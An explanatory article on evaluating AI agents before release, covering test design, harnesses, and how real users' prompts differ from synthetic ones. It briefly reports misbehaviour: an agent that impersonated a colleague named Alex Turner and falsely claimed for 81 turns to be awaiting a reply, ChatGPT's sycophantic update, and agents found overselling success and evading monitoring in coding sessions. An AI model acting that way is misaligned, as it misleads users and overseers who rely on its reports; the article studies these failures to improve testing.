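# Testing AI agents before release with prompts drawn from real use

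## What is being tested when an agent is given realistic prompts?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Companies sell agents that write and repair code, compile research, operate a desktop computer or deal with customers. Before a developer releases a new version, it usually tests the agent on realistic prompts, which are requests taken from records of real use or written to closely resemble them. Developers run these tests to find out whether the agent does its job and to estimate how often it will do something harmful once the public has it.

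One example is a support agent for an online shop. Customers write to it in a chat window. It can look up orders in the shop's database and issue refunds within rules the shop has set.

### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

A chatbot without tools answers a question with text, which a tester can read and judge. The shop's agent has to pick the right order among several, compare the delivery date with the refund rules, send money and then tell the customer what it has done. That message can be fluent and friendly even if the agent has refunded the wrong item.

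Mistakes in early steps also carry forward. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model of this, in which an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting through *t* steps is then *p*^*t*. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time and a 69-step job about half the time. Raising accuracy to 99.5% doubles the length of job it can complete half the time, to about 138 steps, though a tester would hardly notice the difference on single questions.

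Real agents depart from both assumptions, since they sometimes catch their own mistakes and their accuracy per step changes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, though this had little effect on models that reason before answering. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats independent compounding only as a "useful null model". In the pattern it describes, runs tend to end either well or very badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

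Agents often go wrong long before the failure shows. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate the full records of 95 failed attempts by systems of several cooperating agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the attempt. In 72% of the attempts, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. The paper also describes an attempt in a simulated software company, where an agent had to get some information from a colleague named Alex Turner over the office chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

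A developer also cannot always undo the damage by restarting the agent from an earlier point. Wang and colleagues counted 35 of the 95 cases in which that would have been enough. A restart does not bring back a refund that has left the shop's account, and the restarted agent may send the money again. Testers therefore need a copy of the shop's systems in which no real money is sent when the agent issues a mistaken refund.

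### The parts of a test

Sources use different names for the parts of such a test. The definitions here follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with plainer words for a few of its terms.

A *test case* is one prompt with its starting environment and a stated criterion of success. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one test case. Developers usually run each test case several times because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. The *transcript* is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls and their results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends, which may differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether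 the run succeeded. A *test suite* is a maintained collection of test cases.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built an influential public suite around a simulated shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders. A test case for the support agent can follow the same pattern:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "hi, the blue water bottle that came last week leaks, can i get my money back" |
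| Starting database | The date is 12 March. The customer has logged in and has two orders. Order 1041, delivered 5 March, holds a blue water bottle (£24) and a lunch box (£18). Order 0987, delivered 2 January, holds another blue water bottle (£22). There are no refunds on record. |
| Shop's rules, which the agent can read | Refund faulty items within 30 days of delivery, to the card that paid for them. |
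| Check on the final database | There is exactly one new refund, of £24, for the bottle in order 1041, to the original card. Every other record matches the starting database. |
| Check on the reply | The agent tells the customer that £24 is going back to the original card, and promises nothing further. |

A run passes only if it meets both the database check and the reply check. An agent fails the database check if it refunds the whole of order 1041, picks the January bottle, or writes "your refund is on its way" without issuing a refund. An agent that issues the correct refund but tells the customer to expect £42 fails the reply check. Neither check covers the order in which the agent looked things up. Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

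Without the words "last week", the customer could mean either bottle, and a sensible agent would ask which one. Yao and colleagues revised their instructions until only one final database could count as correct, and ran each retail case more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguity. When a case requires the agent to ask a question, a second language model can play the customer and answer from instructions that the agent never sees.

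Checks of this kind still pass some bad runs. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass even if it processed a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, which their shop's policy requires. To catch such violations, a developer has to grade the transcript as well.

Current models handle most such cases, though far from all. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 98 retail cases, with hidden checks that the order and refund were correct and that no unrelated customers or items were changed. Kimi-K3 did best on retail, passing 82% of its runs, and Claude Opus 5 passed 81%. Retail was on average the easiest of the five business areas tested. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so a monitor that looked only for crashes or malformed tool calls would have missed them. The researchers wrote the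 cases themselves, with invented records, and deliberately released no customer logs. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle requests that the researchers considered typical.

### Testing the model and its software together

The software that turns a model into an agent is usually called a *harness* or *scaffold*. It controls what the model sees at each step, carries out the tool calls, trims the conversation when it grows too long, and stops the run. Anthropic states that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

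The choice of harness can greatly affect an agent's score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran the same models in four harnesses. On 100 office workflows, each spread over several simulated days, the model Kimi K2.7 averaged 70 points out of 100 in OpenCode and 12 in Codex CLI. Every Codex CLI run ended normally and left something for the grader to score.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, give reason to doubt that gaps like this are common. Earlier comparisons had seldom checked how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses on 45 hard programming tasks. At the median, the result changed on 13% of tasks when they switched harnesses, and on the same share when they reran the same harness. Some pairings of model and harness did show large effects, though in opposite directions. OpenCode scored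 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another.

The two studies used different tasks and mostly different harnesses, so they do not contradict each other. Both imply that a developer cannot infer how a harness will affect one model from results for another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) advises researchers who want to compare models to test each one in several harnesses. If they want to evaluate the system that users will get, it allows them to count the harness's influence as part of what they measure. The right course for a shop about to release a support agent is to test the model in the harness it will ship with.

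A harness can also break when the model itself hasn't changed. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The API, which other developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected. One of the changes introduced a bug in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. The software should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn, and the agent lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. A test that runs from start to finish without a long pause would not trigger the bug, but real users often leave their work and come back to it.

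### Capability tests and regression tests

Developers use test cases in two ways. *Capability tests* measure whether an agent has gained new abilities. They should start with a low pass rate, because they are meant to show progress on tasks the agent still often fails. For the shop, one might involve a customer who paid partly with a gift card and wants to return one item from a three-for-two offer. *Regression tests*, which probably include the leaking bottle case, are cases the agent already passes. The developer reruns them after each change to check that the agent hasn't lost an ability, so their pass rate should stay close to 100%.

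Once the agent reliably handles a case, such as the gift-card return, that case is of little further use for measuring progress, and Anthropic suggests moving it into the regression suite.

A pass rate means different things for capability tests and regression tests. A 60% pass rate on capability tests leaves useful room for improvement, while a fall from 99% to 95% on regression tests is a sign that something has broken. Averaging the two can hide the break, because gains on hard cases offset losses on easy ones. Descript, a company whose agent edits video, runs two separate suites for this or a similar reason.

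### Offline and online evaluation

All the tests so far are *offline evaluation*, in which the developer runs the agent on stored cases and no user is exposed to the result. *Online evaluation* measures the agent on live traffic, for instance by giving two versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), offline evaluation catches known kinds of failure before release, and online evaluation detects new kinds and shifts in what users ask for.

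Online evaluation is arguably more realistic than offline evaluation, but it is slow and it tests on real customers. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at Meta in which each live experiment on a chat assistant takes seven days to produce results, with room for only a handful of the versions that teams would like to compare. Mistakes are more serious when the agent handles money. At the Latin American bank Nubank, one mishandled action can cause a significant loss, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026). Nubank first scores each candidate version offline, on real or simulated conversations, and runs live comparisons only on versions whose scores hold steady or improve.

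This order makes sense only if offline scores predict what happens online. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation, though their paper is a company's account of its own pipeline. The Meta team's raw offline score, meant to predict whether a new version would make users more engaged, got the direction wrong in 31 of 113 comparisons with later live experiments. A fuller version, calibrated against earlier experiments, never got it wrong in the same set. A shop that uses an untested offline score to judge whether its agent handles refunds correctly runs the same kind of risk, even though it isn't measuring engagement.

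### A test suite is a guess about users

Whoever assembles a test suite is guessing what users will ask, how they will phrase it, and how often each kind of request will come up. The pass rate depends on that guess as well as on the agent. Suppose the shop's agent handles 98% of simple refund requests and 50% of disputes over missing parcels. On a suite with nine refund requests for every dispute, it scores about 93%. If disputes turn out to make up 40% of what customers write, the same agent succeeds about 79% of the time. If nobody thought to include customers who complain about two orders in one message, the suite doesn't test how the agent handles them. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create "false confidence" when they do not match real usage. Safety tests have the same problem, because an agent that never misbehaves on a developer's prompts may misbehave on requests the developer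 never imagined.

This has happened to experienced developers. Another of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints was an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen to run. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

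Even live tests can miss bad behavior if the developer measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT, then more a chatbot than an agent, flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company relied on the favorable results. It began withdrawing the update within days.

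A bad guess about how an agent will be used can also make it look worse than it is. Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests were single-attempt coding problems, which didn't measure the model's gains on longer work.

The main remedy is to replace guesses with records of what users did. Later sections cover how much real prompts differ from invented ones, where developers find real ones, and how to turn a logged session into a test that anyone can repeat and grade. They also cover how much such tests can predict, whose conversations a developer may use, and how to keep a test suite up to date as use changes after launch.

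## How do real users' prompts differ from prompts written for a test?

Researchers have measured the difference most thoroughly in programming, where many people publish their sessions with coding agents. The standard public tests for these agents are the SWE-bench family, which uses bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The agent reads a report or request and edits the project, and it passes if its changes satisfy automated tests.

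Most of these texts began with real people and real problems, so they are not synthetic prompts in the usual sense. But those people were writing for other programmers, who would have to understand the problem from the text alone. People write differently to an agent that already has their code open.

### What people type to coding agents

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from two SWE-bench suites. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and added at most a stray detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark texts gave so little information. The rest also included details such as the steps to reproduce the fault, the software versions involved, or the expected behavior. In tone, 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark texts were formal.

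However, real requests are not always short. They averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 of the benchmark with the shortest prompts in the comparison. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this average. It covers 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions that 899 developers had saved in public code repositories. A third of the messages had 50 characters or fewer, such as "Nope, still gray." Another 9% exceeded 1,000 characters, and some of these were mostly pasted error logs. A test writer who aims for the average length will write prompts of a kind that few people type.

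Many of the short messages made sense only in the middle of a session. Only 6% of all messages asked the agent to build something new, while 25% asked it to adjust existing or in-progress code. Another 24% reported that something was broken. Developers usually described the symptom ("table doesn't update until I refresh") and left the diagnosis to the agent. About 40% of the messages were in languages other than English.

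In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) assembled a second public collection, with almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from developers who had installed a logging tool. Kim and colleagues drew their real requests from this collection. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code or behavior (18% of prompts), while requests to write new code made up 12%. In sessions with Claude Code, which make up over two-thirds of the collection, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of all turns, and the agent stopped to ask a question on about 3%.

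A language model rated most of these sessions as largely successful. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found two common patterns. Either the user cut the session off before the agent delivered anything useful, or the agent did work unrelated to the request. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user corrected it. In another, the user asked the agent to update a README file, but it began running installation commands, so the user stopped it and repeated the request. A test that gives the agent a single prompt and checks the final code would count such a session as one failure, and would not show whether the agent could recover after a correction.

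In some respects, both collections probably make agents look better than they are. SWE-chat includes a session only if the developer saved some work from it, so many abandoned sessions are missing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100. The developers are also unusual. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool, and two-thirds of the repositories in *Programming by Chat* have a single contributor.

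### The mix of requests at JetBrains

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, a position paper by Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), analyzed 4,782 sessions from the everyday work of engineers who use JetBrains' programming software. The sessions contained roughly 14,000 user messages. A language model assigned each message to one of 16 kinds of request, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature, planning a change, explaining the project's code, reviewing changes or running a command, with separate labels for greetings and for messages that fit nowhere else.

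New features (54.7%) and bug fixes (39.1%) make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, one of the harder SWE-bench suites, but about 45% of the messages in the JetBrains sessions. Many of the other messages have no counterpart in the benchmark. In sessions with at least three user messages, for instance, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% were questions about how the project's own code works.

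The labels are rough. When three models classified the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on an average of 76% of messages, and the researchers had no human labels to show which model was right. Errors at that rate could substantially change the smaller categories, but they are very unlikely to explain the difference between 45% and 93.8%.

About half of the sessions (50.9%) contained a single user message, and a third contained three or more. The 90th percentile was eight messages. Slinko and colleagues focus on the longer third because they are interested in interactive agents. For the other sessions, a test with one prompt may have about the right number of messages, even if the prompt is unlike those real users write.

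The researchers then ran the same classifier on 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections, again keeping the longer ones. The collection behind *Programming by Chat* was the most similar to JetBrains's, but had more planning requests. Requests to run things dominated the DataClaw collection, while SWE-chat had many requests for both running and planning. A developer who uses one of these collections to represent its own users is therefore still guessing what those users ask for. The choice of labels also matters. Baumann and colleagues, who used eight categories and included sessions of all lengths, had found that understanding code was the most common specific request in SWE-chat.

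Slinko and colleagues propose a score for how closely a test suite matches a chosen group of users. It compares three distributions: how many messages sessions contain, what kinds of request the messages make, and which kind follows which. For each distribution, let *p* be a category's share among the users and *q* its share in the test suite, and let *m* be the average of the two. The similarity is one minus a standard measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

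similarity = 1 − ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) − ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The alignment score combines the three similarities as a geometric mean:

score = 100 × (length × kind × order)^(1/3)

Suppose every customer of the online shop sends a single message, half of them about refunds and half about missing parcels, but the shop's test suite contains only refund requests. For refunds, *p* = 0.5, *q* = 1 and *m* = 0.75. For parcels, *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0 and *m* = 0.25. The two sums are 0.208 and 0.415. Subtracting half of each from 1 gives the similarity in kind, 1 − 0.104 − 0.208, or about 0.69. The similarity in order is also 0.69, because the score counts the start and end of a session as steps, and the similarity in length is 1. The suite scores 100 × (1 × 0.69 × 0.69)^(1/3), or about 78.

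A suite that ignores half the customers can score about 78, as high as the JetBrains team's best version of SWE-Bench Pro. The original benchmark scores zero against the longer JetBrains sessions because none of its tasks has three messages. Splitting each task into three messages raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions about the code raises it to 77.8. The score is useful for choosing between candidate suites, but a 78 does not mean that a suite closely matches real use. Slinko and colleagues sensibly ask developers to publish the three similarities beside the total.

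### Do the differences change scores?

A test could be very different from real use and still give the right answer. The JetBrains team examined one difference, that real users reveal what they want gradually. A language model split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three successive messages and was instructed to keep every requirement and add none. Four models then attempted the original and split versions three times each in the same harness. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of a run. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between identical runs. The researchers ran no significance tests, so they could have missed a small effect.

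Kim and colleagues found a clearer effect by removing information instead of spreading it out. They rewrote each description of 381 SWE-bench tasks in several versions, changing the content or style but keeping the task and its automated tests the same. When the descriptions were as sparse and casual as real requests, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models. The best model's share fell from 53.9% to 45.9%.

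Casual wording alone made no measurable difference. When the rewritten text kept all the original information, average success didn't change on bug fixes and fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points on feature requests. Removing the steps to reproduce a bug and the details of the user's system also had little effect. But when the researchers also removed the statement of what the software should do, success on bug fixes fell by another 8 points. For feature requests, the most useful extra information was the reason for wanting the feature. Only 5% of real prompts contain either a statement of what the software should do or a reason for wanting the feature.

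The sparser prompts also changed how models compared. Qwen3.7 Plus narrowly led MiMo V2.5 Pro on the original texts and narrowly trailed it on the realistic ones, while costing about two and a half times as much per task. Neither lead was large enough to matter, but a developer who looked only at the original scores might have paid more for a model that was no better. The study did not include the strongest models of its time, which may be better at inferring what a user left out.

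Part of the 6.4-point loss may reflect wrong guesses about what users wanted but didn't say. If a user says only that a page crashes on empty input, the agent could make the page show an error message or do nothing, and either might satisfy that user. The automated tests accept only the behavior that the original report described. The agents in this experiment had nobody to ask, while an agent in real use could sometimes avoid a wrong guess by asking the user. But agents in SWE-chat rarely ask, so many of those wrong guesses would probably still reach users.

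An earlier project, *Saving SWE-bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2026), also rewrote benchmark tasks as messages a developer would type into a chat window, using patterns from real interactions. Its rewrites made the descriptions less specific but kept each task to a single message. Kim and colleagues count it among the studies that reveal a gap between benchmarks and real use. They object that it changed several properties of the text at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the scores. The most important difference from the JetBrains pilot seems to be that the JetBrains agents eventually received every requirement, whereas an agent working from a less specific description may never learn some of them.

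Agents' success rates can fall much further when the user reveals requirements gradually. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate the developer in 75 coding tasks. The simulated user opened with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and introduced further requirements one at a time. The researchers modelled it on a type of user common in SWE-chat, who writes tersely and keeps correcting details. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given the full description at the start and 26.7% when working with the simulated user. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

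The JetBrains experiment also revealed a task in stages, but its result does not contradict this one, because its messages were fixed in advance and each made sense as a separate step. The agents in SWE-INTERACT had to discover the goal, revise work they had already done and remember requirements over about seven user messages. When Raghavendra and colleagues examined 287 failed runs, forgotten requirements made up roughly a third of the causes they identified, and technical mistakes another third. About 12% were cases in which the simulated user never mentioned a requirement, which is a fault in the test. The researchers had also picked tasks with many layers of requirements, so scores are unlikely to halve on ordinary requests.

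### Search engines and help desks

Outside programming, most of the evidence concerns systems that find documents, which is one part of what a support agent does. The closest case to the online shop is a university chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested the chatbot's search component with 1,851 questions that a language model wrote from the university's web pages and 322 that students supplied in a survey.

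The model wrote full, formal sentences, such as one asking which administrative requirements apply to registering for the following semester. Students wrote questions like "Timetable?" The model's questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the model's, and none of the model's questions were in the academic calendar category.

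The search component placed the right page among its top five results for 82–90% of synthetic questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53–55% of the students' questions. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular pages would also have scored 55%. The configuration that scored highest on synthetic questions combined search by meaning with search for exact words. On the students' questions, it scored slightly lower than search by meaning alone and took 1.7 times as long. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as an inverted ranking, but the reversal amounts to only three questions out of 165. There is stronger evidence that the configuration's advantage of nearly five points on synthetic questions disappeared on the students' questions.

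Those 165 are the student questions that a single page could answer. The other 157, or 49%, depended on live information or the student's own circumstances, or were too ambiguous to match to a page. A model that writes questions from documents produces only questions those documents answer, so the synthetic set never tested whether the chatbot would say when it couldn't answer. The shop's tests could easily have the same gap if it generated prompts from its refund policy. The students were recalling questions for a survey, though, and may have written more curtly than they would to a chatbot.

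Synthetic queries also inflate scores in web search. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared 51 human queries with 31 written by language models. The synthetic queries were longer, and search systems generally scored higher on them. The systems' ranking changed less than their scores, but systems built on GPT models had an advantage on queries written by GPT-4. A developer who uses a model to write tests for an agent built on the same model could run into this bias. The size of the bias is uncertain because the study used so few queries, all from one collection.

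The gap is sometimes small. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) covers searches in which people vaguely describe something whose name they have forgotten. Model-written queries gave nearly the same results as the official ones on all measures but one, perhaps because the official queries are also long descriptions. Human examples can also narrow the gap. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), queries written by a language model alone were too specific and too formal for scientific search. When the researchers gave the model similar human queries to imitate, people who compared its queries with human-written ones mostly called it a tie.

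However, prompts that sound human don't necessarily test an agent the way real users' prompts do. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written queries varied more in grammar than human ones but still led to different evaluation results.

### What synthetic prompts do better

Synthetic prompts cost almost nothing and can be written before a product has any users. They also cover topics more evenly. A random 165 of Kucia and Gawlik's synthetic questions covered 93% of the topics in the full synthetic set, whereas a quarter of the students' answerable questions led to one page, the academic calendar. A sample of real messages would be an inefficient way to test whether the shop's agent can apply every clause of the refund policy, because hundreds of customers would ask about the same two clauses.

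Privacy is a strong reason to use synthetic prompts in medicine. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* used models to play both patients and advisers, and gives patient privacy and safety as the main benefit. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health* used invented scenarios to test a chatbot without risk to patients, but says checks with real patients are necessary before wide use. Synthetic prompts are also easier to publish. JetBrains released its rewritten tasks but not its customers' sessions, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor keeps CursorBench, which it drew from real sessions, private.

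The most underrated advantage of prompts written for a test may be control over what varies. In real traffic, people who write vague prompts may also have harder problems, so we can't isolate the effect of vagueness by comparing their success with that of careful writers. Kim and colleagues could identify the value of stating the desired behavior only because they wrote several versions of the same request. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) applies this method to fairness by rewriting search queries to suit different user profiles. The variants moderately changed how systems ranked and consistently exposed unequal results between profiles. Human assessors agreed that the queries fitted the profiles, but a comparison with queries typed by such users would be stronger evidence that the variants are realistic.

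Testers almost always have to invent prompts for rare situations, because a suite that matches real frequencies will contain few or no dangerous requests. Slinko and colleagues warn that optimizing their alignment score pushes the share of rare requests towards zero. They recommend testing cases such as destructive commands in a separate set and reporting those results separately. The shop's set might include a customer who asks for a refund to somebody else's card.

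### Matching the prompts to the claim

How realistic the prompts should be depends on what the developer wants to claim. An invented request is enough to show that the shop's agent *can* process a gift-card return, provided the tools and database behave like the real ones. Copying customers' spelling and slang is probably a low priority, since casual wording barely affected the coding agents.

Claiming that a new version is better than the old one requires more care. The web-search study gives some evidence that rankings can hold even when prompts are unrealistic. But the comparisons of the university's search configurations and of the two coding models show that an apparent advantage can disappear when prompts contain less information. Test prompts should therefore leave out the information that real users leave out. If users normally correct the agent over several messages, the test should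 include those messages too, because an agent's success and cost on complete requests don't reliably predict its success and cost in such conversations.

To estimate how *often* the agent will fail, a developer also needs prompts in the right proportions, taken from its own users over a recent period. This applies to safety too. Baumann and colleagues cite the research group Transluce's analysis of SWE-chat, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in 1.9%. Invented prompts could show that an agent is capable of either behavior, but not how often it happens in real use. The percentages also don't transfer to the shop, because its customers ask for different things and rarely read a log of what the agent did.

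## Where do test prompts come from before an agent has users?

Before release, a developer has no production data (records of real users' sessions with the finished product). The closest substitute comes from a trial in which some outsiders use the agent for their own purposes. Prompts invented by a language model are the easiest to get but the least like real use.

### Trials with outside users

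Some of the best-documented recent trials tested GOV.UK Chat, developed by the Government Digital Service (GDS). It answers questions using the British government's published guidance and takes no actions for users, so it is simpler than the shop's agent. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a first pilot on the web. In a second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the government's phone app.

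The pilots revealed problems that a team could easily miss when writing its own prompts. Some users phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer confidently, and some got no answer, so GDS let it ask clarifying questions. Other users wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the service doesn't offer. GDS also counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful answer, and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them.

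Staff read the logs as well as the scores. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team avoided fixes aimed at a single failed question, because an improvement had to work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

People who join a trial are not typical users. The app pilot reached only iPhone owners willing to install a test version, and they averaged about four questions each. *GOV.UK Chat launches* (GDS, 2026) reports more than 15,000 questions from more than 7,800 people in roughly the first seven weeks after a quiet launch in March 2026, or about two each. Some of those people had only just started using it, so the comparison is rough, but trial users probably explore more than the public does. The difference may not have mattered much here, since GDS saw the same level of performance after launch as in the recent pilot.

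A trial's safeguards can also keep some prompts out of the record. According to DSIT, the ministry GDS belongs to, GOV.UK Chat rejects any question if it detects an email address, phone number or card number, and stores only questions that pass this check. A shop with the same filter would lose messages from customers who type their email address to identify themselves.

### Use by the developer's own staff

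Staff can try an agent long before outsiders can. GOV.UK Chat began with a small number of internal users before a private pilot with about 1,000 users, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. Anthropic at first improved Claude Code mainly through feedback from employees and outside users, then added automated tests, starting with narrow areas such as concision and file edits.

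People also notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes human testers who saw that early versions of the system tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic PDFs. The automated tests had missed this.

The less the staff resemble the customers, the more biased staff use is. Anthropic's programmers are fairly similar to the people who buy Claude Code, but their use of it still did not reveal the bug in idle sessions. The shop's employees aren't waiting for their own money when they ask the agent for a refund. They also know that a refund attaches to an order, so they might type "refund the bottle in 1041", which few customers would.

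### A person playing the agent

If the agent doesn't work yet, a person can secretly play its part. In this approach, called the *Wizard of Oz* method, participants type to what they believe is a computer while a hidden operator, the wizard, writes the replies. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg justify the deception in *Wizard of Oz Studies* by pointing out that people adapt their language to whoever they are talking to. Conversations between two people are therefore unreliable evidence of how people write to a machine.

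In one of their studies, participants planned a trip to the Greek islands with a simulated travel agency. The wizard chose replies from menus containing about 40 pages of prepared text, because slow or inconsistent answers would have made participants suspicious. The researchers kept the tasks open, with several acceptable outcomes, because people who get detailed instructions may repeat their wording. Some applications needed 20 to 40 pilot sessions before the simulation worked well enough. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and offered to destroy the data.

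The participants were still pretending to want a holiday. Dahlbäck and colleagues expected this to distort people's goals more than their grammar. Someone who isn't really buying a trip may compare fewer alternatives but will probably use pronouns as usual. For the shop, wizard sessions would be better evidence of how customers phrase a refund request than of how long they will argue about one.

The wizard introduces bias too. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, analyzed three Wizard of Oz studies and found that wizards' behavior can vary significantly, which may change participants' experience. A very capable wizard also leads participants to make requests that the finished agent can't handle. According to *Skyrocketing expectations*, users often stay within the limits of a simple system, but expect to be able to say almost anything to one that converses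 a little better.

The method can produce conversations that a small trial might not. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) collected 2,148 customer-service conversations from 179 participants, some of them about online shopping. The wizards had instructions to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Misunderstandings and uncooperative replies made participants angrier. A shop could collect messages from frustrated customers in this way, but their share of the collection would depend on the wizards' instructions, so it couldn't be used to estimate how often real customers get angry.

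Language models can now write the replies in a Wizard-of-Oz study, so the human "wizard" may only need to supervise. In *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025), a person decided when a prototype assistant should offer help and could override its output.

### Support tickets and search logs

A shop that has been trading for years already has emails and chats between its human support staff and customers with real problems. Anthropic advises developers of live products to turn user-reported failures into test cases, prioritizing those that affect users most. A shop replacing an older support system can use its old tickets in much the same way.

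The wording of old support tickets is a somewhat misleading guide to how users will write to an agent. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) of Amazon compared users' messages to human support staff with their messages to chatbots. A language model rated the messages to humans 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but its ratings for informativeness and clarity did not differ significantly. Old tickets are therefore probably more polite than messages to an agent would be, but contain about the same amount of information.

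Rewriting all the test prompts to sound blunt may not make them realistic. Zhang and Yu trained a small model to recognize what users wanted and tested it on real messages to chatbots. Training only on terse rewrites lowered accuracy by 2.6% compared with training on the original messages, while combining the originals with terse and formal versions raised it by 2.9%. The experiment was about training rather than testing, but it suggests that a single imitation of "chatbot style" poorly represents the range of ways people write.

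Tickets also leave out customers who gave up or found the answer themselves. Search logs from the shop's help pages include some of them, but a search for "refund bottle" doesn't show which bottle the person meant or whether they got their money back. Dahlbäck and colleagues add that people adapt to the limits of an existing system, so its logs are of limited use in designing the next one. For example, someone who types two words into a search box might write a paragraph to an agent.

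A new shop with no support tickets could look at complaints about similar shops on social media. But companies try to move complaints into private messages, so the public conversations are often short and unfinished, as Labat and colleagues note.

### Prompts from domain experts

Experts can cover situations that a small trial is unlikely to include and say what a correct answer must contain. Experts who are also the intended users can supply prompts from their real work. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians in 2026, physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by TechTarget. However, the physicians were OpenAI's own advisers, and such a high pass rate leaves few failures to build harder tests from.

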